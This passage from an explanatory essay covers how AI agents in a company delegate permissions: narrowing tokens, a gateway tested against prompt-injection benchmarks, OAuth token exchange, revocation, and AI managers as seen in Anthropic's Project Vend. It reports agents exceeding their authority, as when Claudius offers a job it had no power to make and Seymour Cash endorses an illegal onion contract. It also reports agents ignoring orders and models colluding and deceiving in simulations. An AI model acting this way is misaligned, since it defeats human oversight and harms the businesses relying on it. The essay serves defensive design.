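Payments can still choose to give less. If it asks for $4,200 to this supplier until noon, Supplier Records gets exactly that. If it asks for $10,000 until midnight, Supplier Records gets $4,500 until 1 p.m., because an intersection can't be larger than either of its inputs.

The permission also excludes the right to edit supplier records, because Payments never had that right. While Supplier Records works under this permission, it can't change the bank details of the supplier it is paying, which preserves some separation of duties. But Supplier Records can still edit bank details when it does its own work.

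### Harmless permissions that combine

Narrowing ensures that a new permission is no broader than the old one, but two narrow permissions can allow more damage together than either could alone. In Muruaga's example, an agent is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. Both permissions can be reasonable and no broader than the ones they came from, but an attacker who controls the agent can use them to read a confidential document and email it to a stranger.

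If Supplier Records can edit bank details and borrows the right to pay, it holds two permissions that separation of duties is meant to keep apart, even though every token in the chain is valid and every step is within its limits.

Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens restrict which tools an agent may use and with what values, but not which permitted actions it takes, in what order or how often. A token that allows a payment of $4,200 would not, on its own, stop the agent from making that payment twice.

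Narrower permissions can also add up to more than the original. Suppose the $5,000 were a limit on Payments' total spending for the day. Payments could give ten agents a token for $4,200 each, and the bank would find each token narrower than the original, although together they would allow $42,000. Asor says that the token format doesn't limit how many agents can receive a permission, and leaves that to the company's other systems. Payments also keeps its original permission, so it can continue making payments itself.

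### A gateway that keeps track

Muruaga's reply is to route every action through a gateway outside the language model, which records what the agents have already done. The gateway applies six conditions, and an action must pass all of them:

- The agent has a verified place in the delegation chain.
- The action is within its narrowed scope, doesn't complete a forbidden combination and fits the remaining budget.
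- The request belongs to this task and isn't a copy from another one.
- A high-impact action has a single-use approval tied to its exact details.
- The gateway can write the action to a log before it happens.
- The action fits the purpose declared at the start.

The gateway checks combinations of actions by type. A company might forbid "read confidential data" and "send outside the company" in the same session. Once an agent has done one, the gateway blocks the other. It also looks for longer sequences, because an attacker could copy a document into a harmless-looking file and then send that file to a colleague's account. The gateway keeps one list of actions for the whole session, so it can catch a combination even if two agents carry out its parts.

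Forbidding pairs of actions in the same session can also block honest work. If the finance manager forbids changing bank details and releasing payments in the same session, the gateway will stop Payments from paying a supplier after Supplier Records has made a genuine correction. Muruaga allows a task's declared purpose to exempt certain pairs, as long as someone sets the exemption before the session starts and the model can't change it. Each exemption also lets an attacker combine the same actions as the honest agent.

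The budgets address repeated use by capping things such as the number of handovers, irreversible effects, computing costs and the total damage an agent could do. An agent that receives a permission gets caps no higher than the sender's, and whatever the sender has already used counts against them.

The damage budget scores each resource between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the effects are to undo and how sensitive the data is. Muruaga's sample scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document and 0.78 for an external email. By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each handover. If the manager starts with a ceiling of 1, the first agent gets 0.7 and the second gets 0.49. Neither can send an external email. The second agent can edit the shared document, but that leaves it with 0.09, too little even for the calendar entry.

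Muruaga proves two results about this design. One is that the set of resources an agent can reach can't grow from one handover to the next. The receiver's scope is no larger than the sender's, its ceiling is no higher, and the amount already used is no lower, so the remaining budget can't be larger. This result requires a complete record of what has been used and the same damage scores for every agent.

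The other result is that no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. Once an agent has carried out one half of a forbidden pair, that action is on record, so the gateway blocks the other half. This holds only if every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list and the list stays fixed during the session. The gateway must also handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could each request one half of a pair at the same moment, and the gateway could approve both requests before recording either.

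The proof is short because the hard part is meeting its assumptions, above all having a complete list of dangerous combinations. A company gets no protection against a combination it hasn't thought of. The guarantee also covers only one session at a time. If Supplier Records changes the bank details in one session and pays in another, the gateway does not detect the combination.

### What the tests found

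Muruaga counts 3,154 test instances, although some overlap. The most important ones use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles office, banking, travel and chat tasks while an attacker tries to misdirect it. Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate step, to test the gateway as if the model had not resisted the attack. No attempt to steal data or money succeeded with the gateway, compared with between 75% and 100% without it, depending on the kind of task.

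Other attacks were harder to stop. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions, such as deleting files, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries. In all, 18 of the 609 attacks in this experiment succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's own task, so the gateway couldn't distinguish them from it. The other four succeeded because Muruaga's list didn't forbid reading and deleting in the same session.

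The gateway's protection depends heavily on the list. In tests on InjecAgent, a benchmark of instructions hidden in the material that agents read, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list. Even with the full list, 60.4% of attacks that cause harm in one step succeeded. Muruaga says other tools should check the details of individual actions.

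The fraudulent invoice belongs in that last category. If the fraudster's account number is already in the supplier file, releasing $4,200 is a single permitted action under the $5,000 limit. The gateway would catch it only if the company had configured it to check something else, such as whether the account had changed recently.

The protection also made the agents less useful. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. In banking, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. A finance department would have to decide whether it could accept that loss. Real approvers would also take time, though the gateway itself checks an action in under a millisecond.

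These figures support strict controls outside the model more clearly than they support narrowing between agents. Progent, an earlier system that applies a company's rules to each tool an agent uses, also blocked every attack in Muruaga's comparison, and the agents completed slightly more tasks with it. Muruaga tested chains of agents mainly through 99 scripted scenarios of two to eight handovers. The gateway gave the expected answer in all of them, which suggests that the software follows its own rules, but we don't yet know how well it would handle real agents that delegate work in unplanned ways. The simulated attacker in the AgentDojo experiment also didn't mix harmful actions with legitimate ones over many turns or adapt to refusals. The gateway did block an eight-step attack in a separate set of tests, but Muruaga designed that set, and no outside team tried to break the system.

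### A badly chosen scope

The bank can check that the permission Payments passed on is narrower than Payments' own, but not that it is the right one. Payments chooses which permission to pass on, and a language model may choose badly.

An AI employee may pass on more permission than the task needs. If Payments is asked to let Intake see the status of one invoice, it could share its view of every invoice for the rest of the day. Niyikiza's rules allow it to pass on even an exact copy of its own permission, although a service may log this as unusual. People make the same mistake, as did the Claude Code users who wrote rules allowing almost any command.

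Giving an agent too little permission also causes problems. An agent that receives a permission for the wrong hour or the wrong invoice has to stop and ask again. Niyikiza warns that if companies set the maximum number of handovers too low, their agents may come under pressure to reuse broader tokens, which defeats the purpose of narrowing.

An attacker could also make the choice, which is more worrying. Niyikiza notes that a compromised or misdirected agent can narrow a permission in a way that suits the attacker and still obey every rule. Suppose the forged email persuades Payments to give Supplier Records permission to pay exactly $4,200 to the fraudster's account before noon. This permission is much narrower than a right to pay up to $5,000 to any supplier, but it is all the fraudster needs. Niyikiza proposes limiting the length of the chain so that fewer agents make such choices, but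 gives no figures on how often models choose badly.

Muruaga takes part of the decision away from the model by having the infrastructure limit the permission to what the receiver's role allows. If Supplier Records' role doesn't include payments, it can't receive the fraudster's permission. This works only if people define the roles carefully, because a role broad enough to cover anything an agent might need would remove very little.

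The external verifier that Tomašev and colleagues suggest could examine the choice itself, for instance by checking why Supplier Records needs to pay an account that nobody has used before. This would be worthwhile for a payment, but probably not for permission to view an invoice for an hour. But an agent that has to consult a verifier can no longer narrow a permission and pass it on without waiting for anyone, which is the main convenience of these tokens.

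## The case for asking a central server at each handover

Agents save time by passing on permissions without consulting anyone, but a company may accept a delay when the permission lets an agent move money. Under a third position, Payments can't give Supplier Records any permission itself, however narrow. It can only ask the company's authorization server to do so. The server checks the request against rules that people have written and, if they allow it, issues a new token for that handover. The next handover needs a new request.

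The server can use information that an agent lacks. When Payments requests permission for Supplier Records to pay an invoice, the server can check whether Supplier Records also has permission to edit bank details, and refuse if it does, so that no single agent can do both. The server can also keep a running total, so that Payments couldn't exceed a daily limit of $5,000 by having ten colleagues authorised to spend $4,200 each. It would issue one token and refuse the other nine, although that token would have to stop working after one use.

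People who want to ban agents from granting permissions might accept this arrangement, provided no language model makes the decision and no agent can edit the rules.

### Trading one token for another

The established method is token exchange, in which a program gives the authorization server a token it has received and gets back a different one to use elsewhere. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), published through the IETF as RFC 8693, adds this method to the OAuth standard.

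Suppose the finance manager has authorised Intake to handle incoming invoices on her behalf. Intake asks Payments to pay the $4,200 invoice and attaches a token that names the manager and Intake. This token lets Intake request a payment from Payments, but the bank won't accept it. Payments therefore needs another:

1. Payments proves its identity to the authorization server. The standard lets each company decide whether to require this, but warns that without it, anyone who stole a token could trade it for others.
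2. Payments sends the token it got from Intake as the "subject token", which identifies the person on whose behalf it is asking.
3. It adds an "actor token", which identifies Payments as the party that will act.
4. It names the service where it wants to use the new token, in this case the bank, and the scope it wants.
5. The server checks that both tokens are valid and applies the company's rules. It can refuse, or grant a different scope from the one Payments asked for, in which case it must tell Payments what the new scope is.
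6. The server issues the new token, usually with an expiry time.

In simplified form, the result might look like this:

```
{
  "issuer":   "company authorization server",
  "audience": "bank",
  "subject":  "finance manager",
  "scope":    "release-payment",
  "expires":  "10:05 a.m.",
  "act": {
    "subject": "Payments",
    "act": { "subject": "Intake" }
  }
}
```

The main subject is the finance manager, because the agents are working for her. The outer "act" entry names the current actor, Payments, and the entry nested inside it names Intake, which acted earlier. If the work had also passed through Supplier Records, that name would appear between the other two.

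If Payments had left out the actor token, the server could have issued a token that named only the manager, and the bank could not have known that an agent was involved. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation and reserve "delegation" for tokens that also name the actor. The standard permits both, so a company that wants to know which agent made a payment must require delegation.

A token can also carry a "may_act" entry, which names a party allowed to become the actor. If the token from Intake named Payments there, the server could accept a request from Payments and refuse one from Supplier Records. The entry only identifies the party and can't set a separate expiry time or spending limit for it.

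### A list of names is not a limit

Naming every agent in the chain does not by itself restrict what a token allows. Under the standard, services must base access decisions on the token's main contents and the current actor, and must not consider earlier actors, which are listed for information only. The bank can log that Intake started the request, but the authorization server would have to enforce any rule against payments that began with Intake.

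The new token also doesn't have to be narrower than the old one. In the example, Intake could only request a payment, but Payments received permission to release one. Jones and colleagues suggest using scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but they don't require the new scope to fit inside the previous one. The bank can't check whether it does, because it receives only the final token. With the signed chains that agents can narrow offline, the bank receives every token and compares them.

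This freedom is useful because Intake can start a payment without holding permission to pay, so an attacker who takes over Intake gains less. But security then depends on the server's rules. If the server approved any request from a known agent, agents would gain more and more access, and the server would record this without preventing it.

The scope in the example also doesn't specify an amount, so "release-payment" would cover $4,200 or $50,000 unless the bank applied its own limit. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two attempts to make delegated authority more precise. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request more detailed permissions than a fixed scope allows. Transaction Tokens would carry information about the original authorisation through a chain of people and agents, to help ensure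 that each delegation narrows it.

Even the list of names may be unreliable when several servers handle the chain. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain from one exchange to the next. Their draft defines six formats, some of which disclose only part of the chain. Partial disclosure would suit a company that does not want its bank to know the name of every agent it runs.

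### Connecting the agent to a person

The bank also needs a reason to believe that Payments works for the finance manager. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. The paper proposes a signed credential that identifies the agent, describes its properties, lists its permissions and their limits, and links the agent to the user. The credential extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard, so services wouldn't have to start from scratch.

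South and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight. They would have the user authorise the agent with particular booking services, which store the credit card details and enforce a spending limit. If the user instead put the card details in the prompt and told the agent to stay within a budget, the budget would hold only as long as the model followed instructions. By the same reasoning, the $5,000 limit should be enforced by a system that Payments can't override.

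The credential can also describe what an agent is unable to do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary account. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment. It adds a standard caveat to its diagnosis, but the doctor overlooks the caveat. If the login had included the agent's limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video. An authorization server could also use such information at a handover, for instance to refuse access to scanned invoices to an agent that can't read images.

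South and colleagues also want people to be able to state permissions in ordinary language, which software would turn into rules that others can audit. This would help a finance manager who doesn't write code. But if she wrote "pay routine bills", the software would have to decide whether an invoice with new bank details was routine, and she would catch a mistake only if she thought to check the rules for that case.

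The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has a community group on AI and identity that published a white paper in October 2025 calling for action on the problem. In a filing to NIST the following March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) wrote that people and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing. A company can't rely on a server to make careful decisions about each handover if its systems support only broad roles.

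### What NIST asked and what it heard

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper that NIST issued in February, asked the public how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone. It also asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie its identity to a person's so that the person could approve what it did, and how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. No question dealt directly with one agent handing authority to another, although the same problems arise there. The planned project would focus on agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

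According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told a conference that about 650 people and organisations had responded by email, most with dozens of pages attached. More of them wanted existing standards to evolve than wanted something new to replace them. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and decided to cover consumers' agents as well as those in companies. Galluzzo said NIST was still working out basic requirements, including how to establish delegation.

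The August post, which draws on the comments, recommends giving each agent short-lived, narrow tokens and its own identity, bound to the user or system that operates it. NIST also warns of approval fatigue. The digital identity company SpruceID suggested in its comments that an agent needing more access should send a request to a human approver or to "another authorized agent". The request should make sense on its own, so that someone can review it later. Letting another agent approve it would save people's time, but that agent would need the power to grant permissions, which a central server is supposed to keep from agents.

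In October NIST followed up with ten design tenets. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the tenets keep an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. A server that applies fixed rules outside the model fits these tenets well. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet the tenets.

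### Stopping work that has already started

Making permissions revocable is harder than it sounds. Suppose the server issues Payments the bank token at 10:00, and the token works until 10:05. At 10:02 the finance manager phones the supplier, learns that it never asked to change its bank details, and withdraws Intake's authority to act for her. Intake can't start anything new, but Payments can still use its token to make the payment until 10:05.

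Token exchange doesn't solve this problem. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first doesn't automatically cancel the second. They say it may be desirable to pass a cancellation along, but leave that to each system. But a withdrawal works only if it reaches every agent working under the withdrawn authority, especially the last one, which can spend the money.

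The simplest remedy is to make tokens expire quickly. One example token in the standard lasts a minute and another lasts an hour. The one-minute token would have expired by the time the manager hung up, so Payments would have had to ask the server again, and the server could have refused. The one-hour token would have let Payments pay at any time until 11:00.

Alternatively, the bank could ask the server whether a token is still valid each time an agent uses it. Many systems don't do this because checking the signature and expiry time on the spot is faster. NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finalised guidance on tokens in September 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the agencies note that system-wide revocation isn't always possible for tokens that services can check without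 contacting a central service. They also describe ways for identity providers and services to notify one another of cancelled tokens and ended sessions.

To cancel a whole chain, the server could record which token it issued in exchange for which. When the manager withdrew Intake's authority, the server could find every token that descended from Intake's and notify the services that accept them. To block a payment, the notice would still have to reach the bank before Payments used its token there.

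Some security advice goes further and recommends a new decision at every action, as well as at every handover. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article on the website of the access-control company Permit.io, reports that the US National Security Agency recommends a central decision point for each request. The agency is concerned that a system may check permissions once, when an agent starts, and keep relying on an "allow" that is no longer justified. For example, a payment that Payments had good reason to make at 10:00 may no longer be justified at 10:02.

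The same weakness can leave agents running after their supervisor is shut down. Suppose Payments starts a temporary helper to match invoices with orders, and the company then shuts Payments down. The helper keeps running because it is a separate program with its own token. It may even keep its access after that token expires. The exchange standard allows a server to issue a "refresh token", which a program can trade for new access tokens, when the program needs access after the original credential is no longer valid. This is meant for work that continues while the user is away, but it would also let a forgotten helper keep its access.

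Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, counts these orphaned identities among the risks of AI agents, along with dormant credentials that an attacker could exploit. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 discussed how an agent with access to many services may continue to do damage after the organisation isolates one machine. The workshop report calls for more attention to revoking credentials and to containing agents according to what they are authorised to do. For the abandoned helper, that would mean cutting off everything that works under Payments' authority, wherever it runs.

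Companies that sell identity and network products told NIST, in a separate inquiry, that agents need their own credentials, limited authorisation and revocation at machine speed. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among them.

Revocation, however fast, can't undo what an agent has already done. If Supplier Records entered the fraudster's account number at 9:55, cancelling every token at 10:02 would save the $4,200 but leave the number in the file, and next month's payment would go to the fraudster unless somebody restored the old details.

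### Delays, outages and stolen keys

Asking the server at each handover adds a delay, but for most AI employees it should be small compared with the time a language model takes to choose its next step. The wait is longer when the rules send a request to a person. A server that referred half its requests to the finance manager would bring back approval fatigue, so this approach works best where people can write rules that settle most requests without human review.

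An outage is a more serious objection. If the server fails, no agent can obtain a new token, and work stops as the old ones expire. This happens sooner when tokens have short lifetimes, so a company that chooses one-minute tokens to stop fraud quickly will also have idle agents about a minute after the server goes down. A backup server helps, and a company could let tokens for harmless tasks, such as reading an invoice's status, last longer than tokens for payments.

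An attacker who steals the server's signing key could forge a token for any agent. In the Storm-0558 attack, intruders used a key meant for consumer accounts to forge tokens for business accounts, and a faulty check accepted the tokens. The NIST and CISA guidance therefore calls for services to verify who issued a token and which service it is for, as Biometric Update reports. It also recommends replacing signing keys in high-impact federal systems after at most 90 days of active use, and keeping keys in isolated storage in systems of moderate impact or higher.

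Offline narrowing shares part of this risk. Its chains also start with a token that a central server has signed, so anyone who stole the server's signing key could start a false chain. The advantage of offline narrowing is that, during an outage, agents can keep dividing up the permissions they already have.

### Two companies, two servers

A central server is easiest to defend inside one company, where everyone can agree on which server to trust. If the supplier's own agent asks when the $4,200 will arrive, the supplier's server can vouch for the agent, but the finance manager's company still has to decide whether to trust that server and whether "accounts assistant" means the same thing in both companies.

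Token exchange can accept a token from another organisation's server, but it leaves the terms of trust to the organisations. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of tokens, even though agents increasingly act for people across organisational boundaries. The draft proposes a shared format, which would let the two servers read each other's tokens. The organisations would still need to agree on what each agent may do and how quickly one server must notify the other of a cancelled permission.

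Until such agreements are common, the finance manager could treat the supplier's agent as an outsider that may ask questions. Intake would look up the payment date and reply without passing any permission outside the company.

### What a request leaves out

The hardest problem is that a server can check who is asking and what they are asking for, but not necessarily why. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should check two records whenever an agent tries to use a tool. One shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The other shows where the information behind the action came from, such as a user's instruction, a retrieved document or an email. Without both, text from a stranger can trick the agent into misusing its authority, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

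The forged request leaves a correct record of who authorized what, but the money still goes to the fraudster. Supplier Records asks for permission to edit a supplier's bank details, which is part of its job, and the server issues a token. Payments asks for permission to release $4,200, which is under its limit, and also receives a token. Both tokens are newly issued and narrow in scope, and each correctly names the finance manager and every agent in between.

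The company could write better rules. The server might refuse to issue a token for editing bank details until the manager had confirmed the change with the supplier, and stop Payments from paying that supplier in the meantime. She would have to make the same phone call as under a ban on agents granting permissions, but the server could approve small requests at midnight without waking her, such as one from Intake to see the invoice's status for an hour.

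These rules work because somebody foresaw that a change of bank details could be a fraud. A more general rule would refuse any payment whose account number came from an unverified email. To apply it, the server needs a record of where the number came from, supplied by the mail system or another source that the agents can't alter. If Intake filled in the record, a persuasive email could lead it to write "confirmed by phone".

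## The case for AI managers with authority over other AI employees

An authorization server can decide only the cases that its rules cover. If a supplier offers a discount for early payment, or two invoices arrive for what may be the same delivery, somebody has to use judgement, and under the other positions that is usually the finance manager. Supporters of AI managers would leave these decisions to AI employees appointed to supervise others, who would have authority to assign work, approve exceptions and set budgets within limits that people have set.

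This would give an agent more power than narrowing does. An AI manager that can't pay anyone itself could raise Payments' limit from $5,000 to $6,000 for one invoice, and that decision would depend on a language model's judgement.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

The argument for AI managers starts with the limit on how many workers one manager can supervise effectively, which management researchers call the "span of control." Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents. The right number depends on the kind of work, and a company that values reliability over cost should give each manager fewer workers. They want designers to establish how many agents one coordinating agent can direct, and how many a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, but they don't estimate either number.

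Suppose a company has 60 AI employees, and each meets five cases a day that no rule covers. A finance manager who handled all 300 would have 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Six AI managers could take 50 cases each, and if they settled nine in ten, only 30 would reach her. She could read 30 properly, but she would depend on the AI managers to send her the right ones.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that a coordinating agent can become a bottleneck, and that a system that depends on one central agent is fragile. For large networks they prefer markets in which agents bid for work, so they aren't arguing for AI managers. But their proposal contains the best answer to the obvious worry about AI managers, which is that nobody knows whether a given agent deserves the job.

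### Authority that grows with a record

Their answer is "graduated authority". A new agent would face strict constraints, such as a cap on the value of each transaction and mandatory oversight. As it built up a good record, people would intervene less. The limit on payments might start at $500 and rise to $5,000. An AI manager might first recommend how to settle exceptions while the finance manager made her own decisions. If the two usually agreed, it might later settle small ones alone. If its reputation suddenly dropped, the system would cancel its active tokens all the way down the delegation chain.

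Companies promote people in much the same way, but an agent's record can be misleading. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest having other agents issue credentials for particular skills, and scoring agents on how they work as well as on their results. Separate credentials would at least stop a company from promoting Payments to manager because it pays invoices well.

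Even an honest record may contain little evidence about the cases that matter most. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its approvals has about a one in twenty chance of making 300 approvals without a mistake. If none of those 300 requests was fraudulent, the record provides no evidence of how well the agent detects fraud. A patient fraudster could also send a few honest invoices before a fraudulent one. When a company replaces the language model behind an agent, as it may do several times a year, the old record becomes weaker evidence of how the agent will perform.

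### Seymour Cash and the office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial of an AI manager in a real but very small business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, had set up a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius ran the shop alone. Claudius lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

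In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius remained the shopkeeper and gained two colleagues. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel for the agents. Claudius could research suppliers but had no payment interface, so it had to check with a human before buying anything.

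Anthropic wanted the manager to stop Claudius from giving away the shop's money. The manager, Seymour Cash, announced that it had to approve every financial decision and that every price needed a margin of at least 50%. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

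The way the two agents reached agreement is more worrying than the approval rate of roughly 89%, which doesn't by itself prove that the manager was careless. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with Andon's founders, Axel Backlund recalls that Seymour Cash would begin as a tough boss. Claudius would then explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Seymour Cash would allow an exception, and after more discussion they would hold the same view. Some nights they talked until morning, drifting from sales to "eternal transcendence".

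In one case, we know the right decision was to refuse. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions to be traded in January. Seymour Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The request had gone through the approval step, and Cash, the approver, had made the problem worse by suggesting similar contracts for other goods.

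### An election and a job offer

Claudius was also unsure who its manager was. Before Seymour Cash started, Claudius held a vote to choose the new chief executive's name. According to Anthropic, an employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg", and a colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for it. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with electing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. The project's overseers took back control and gave the post to Seymour Cash.

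Lukas Petersson, Andon's other founder, gives a slightly different account on Latent Space, in which the man himself convinced Claudius that the vote was for the post, got friends to back him, and resigned the next day. In both accounts, Claudius accepted a new boss because of what people wrote in a chat. A company with AI managers would need to record each appointment in a system that the agents can't edit. Otherwise, a fraudster could claim to be in charge instead of forging an invoice.

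On another occasion, an employee reported seeing people take items without paying. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating a wage of $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum. When a second employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the offer would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway. That approval would have been a safeguard only if someone had given the chief executive, Seymour Cash, the authority to hire, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone had.

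### When manager and worker share a model

Anthropic explains the manager's poor performance partly by the fact that Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and so shared many of the same blind spots. This weakens any approval step in which one agent checks another. The chance that a bad request gets past both is:

P(both miss it) = P(worker misses it) × P(manager misses it, given that the worker did)

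Suppose a worker agent and its manager each miss one forged invoice in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one forgery in a hundred gets past both. If the manager misses exactly the forgeries that the worker misses, one in ten still gets past both, and the second check adds delay but no protection. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same danger on a larger scale, where many agents fail together because they are too similar.

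A manager that ran on a different model might help, although models from different companies can still share weaknesses. Petersson suspects that both agents were "helpful assistants" underneath, whatever their instructions, and that this tendency took over as hours of conversation filled their working memory with each other's messages. If he is right, a manager should also see a short request and the relevant records, and shouldn't chat with the worker about them.

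### What helped more than the manager

Anthropic gives more credit to procedures. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but its quotes became more realistic. Clothius was also a more successful addition than Seymour Cash. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

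The shop did start to make money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports, based on Anthropic's chart, that it made a profit every week from October 2025. Anthropic suspects this happened in spite of the chief executive.

Anthropic changed so much at once that it can't be sure whether Seymour Cash caused the 80% fall in discounts or the rise in refunds. Claudius moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.0 and then 4.5. It also gained a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic kept adjusting the instructions, and the staff grew tired of pressing for deals. Any of these could have reduced the discounts.

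Even a single shop can show that an AI manager can approve most of what it was appointed to restrain, and can endorse an illegal contract. To find out how often this happens, somebody would have to run several shops that are identical except for their managers and plant the same bad requests in each. Some shops would have no manager, some would have a manager running on the same model as the worker, and some would have a manager running on a different model.

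### Did newer models manage better?

The Project Vend results come from models that are now about a year old. By mid-2026 the shop's agents ran on a later Sonnet model, and Backlund told Latent Space that they divided the work quite well. Seymour Cash took on new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius had also become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it needed less restraint from a boss. Better models may therefore make AI managers more useful for coordinating work and less necessary for checking it. Backlund added that Andon had not explored such arrangements enough.

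By then the agents could buy from Amazon themselves. Seymour Cash once told Claudius not to buy a certain item because Seymour Cash would handle the purchase. Claudius was already checking out and completed the order before it read the message. Seymour Cash complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders. Seymour Cash could exercise its authority only through chat messages. If it had been able to suspend Claudius's permission to buy, the order would not have gone through.

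Andon has also put agents in charge of people. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon gave an agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run a San Francisco shop with two human employees. By September $60,000 was left, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes a local reporter's complaint that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. One clerk called Luna a "decent manager" but sometimes ignored its instructions to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and had to be reminded of it before the dismissal.

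At Andon's café in Stockholm, the AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account that Mona suggested using the high-speed oven and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. An AI manager with an all-AI staff would lose the baristas' common sense, and AI employees might not have objected. Tomašev and colleagues use an aviation term, "authority gradient", for a gap in rank or ability so wide that juniors don't speak up. They warn that language models may be reluctant to challenge a request because they tend to please and to follow instructions.

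Pion, a platform that Andon opened to a waiting list in September 2026, is the nearest thing to a company of agents under an AI manager. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian news report, says that a supervising agent, Andonos, assigns tasks to other agents that have email, phones and bank accounts. The owner can step in at any level, or just set a general direction and get updates through Andonos. An owner who relied on those updates would hear of a bad decision only if Andonos reported it. The same article says that the businesses on Pion were still losing money.

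Andon is more hopeful in its launch text, which *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* prints in French. It says that the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by late 2025, and that the shop and the café, which at first lost money because of rent and wages, have improved with newer models. But Andon distinguishes mistakes that disappear as models become more intelligent from behaviour that gets worse. In a simulation where agents compete to make money, it has seen many models collude and deceive since Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic changed its training for Opus 4.8, which greatly reduced the deception, but some of the newest models still collude. A more capable manager that colluded with its workers would be harder to catch than Seymour Cash, which was merely lenient.

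### Contractors instead of managers

The opposing view is that an agent should work like a contractor and have no authority over anyone. *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, a Fortune commentary by Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), describes this as treating the agent as a "service provider". A person defines the result, the scope, the standards, what the agent may decide and when it must ask, and the agent chooses how to do the work. For example, a purchasing agent could run a whole supplier search against cost and quality targets, but it would refer exceptions and important decisions to a person, who remains accountable.

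In Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, such a contract would pair each requirement with a way to verify it and specify in advance who monitors the work. It could also name a backup agent in case the first one fails. If nobody can verify the result of a task, the delegating party should split it into smaller tasks until somebody can verify each one.

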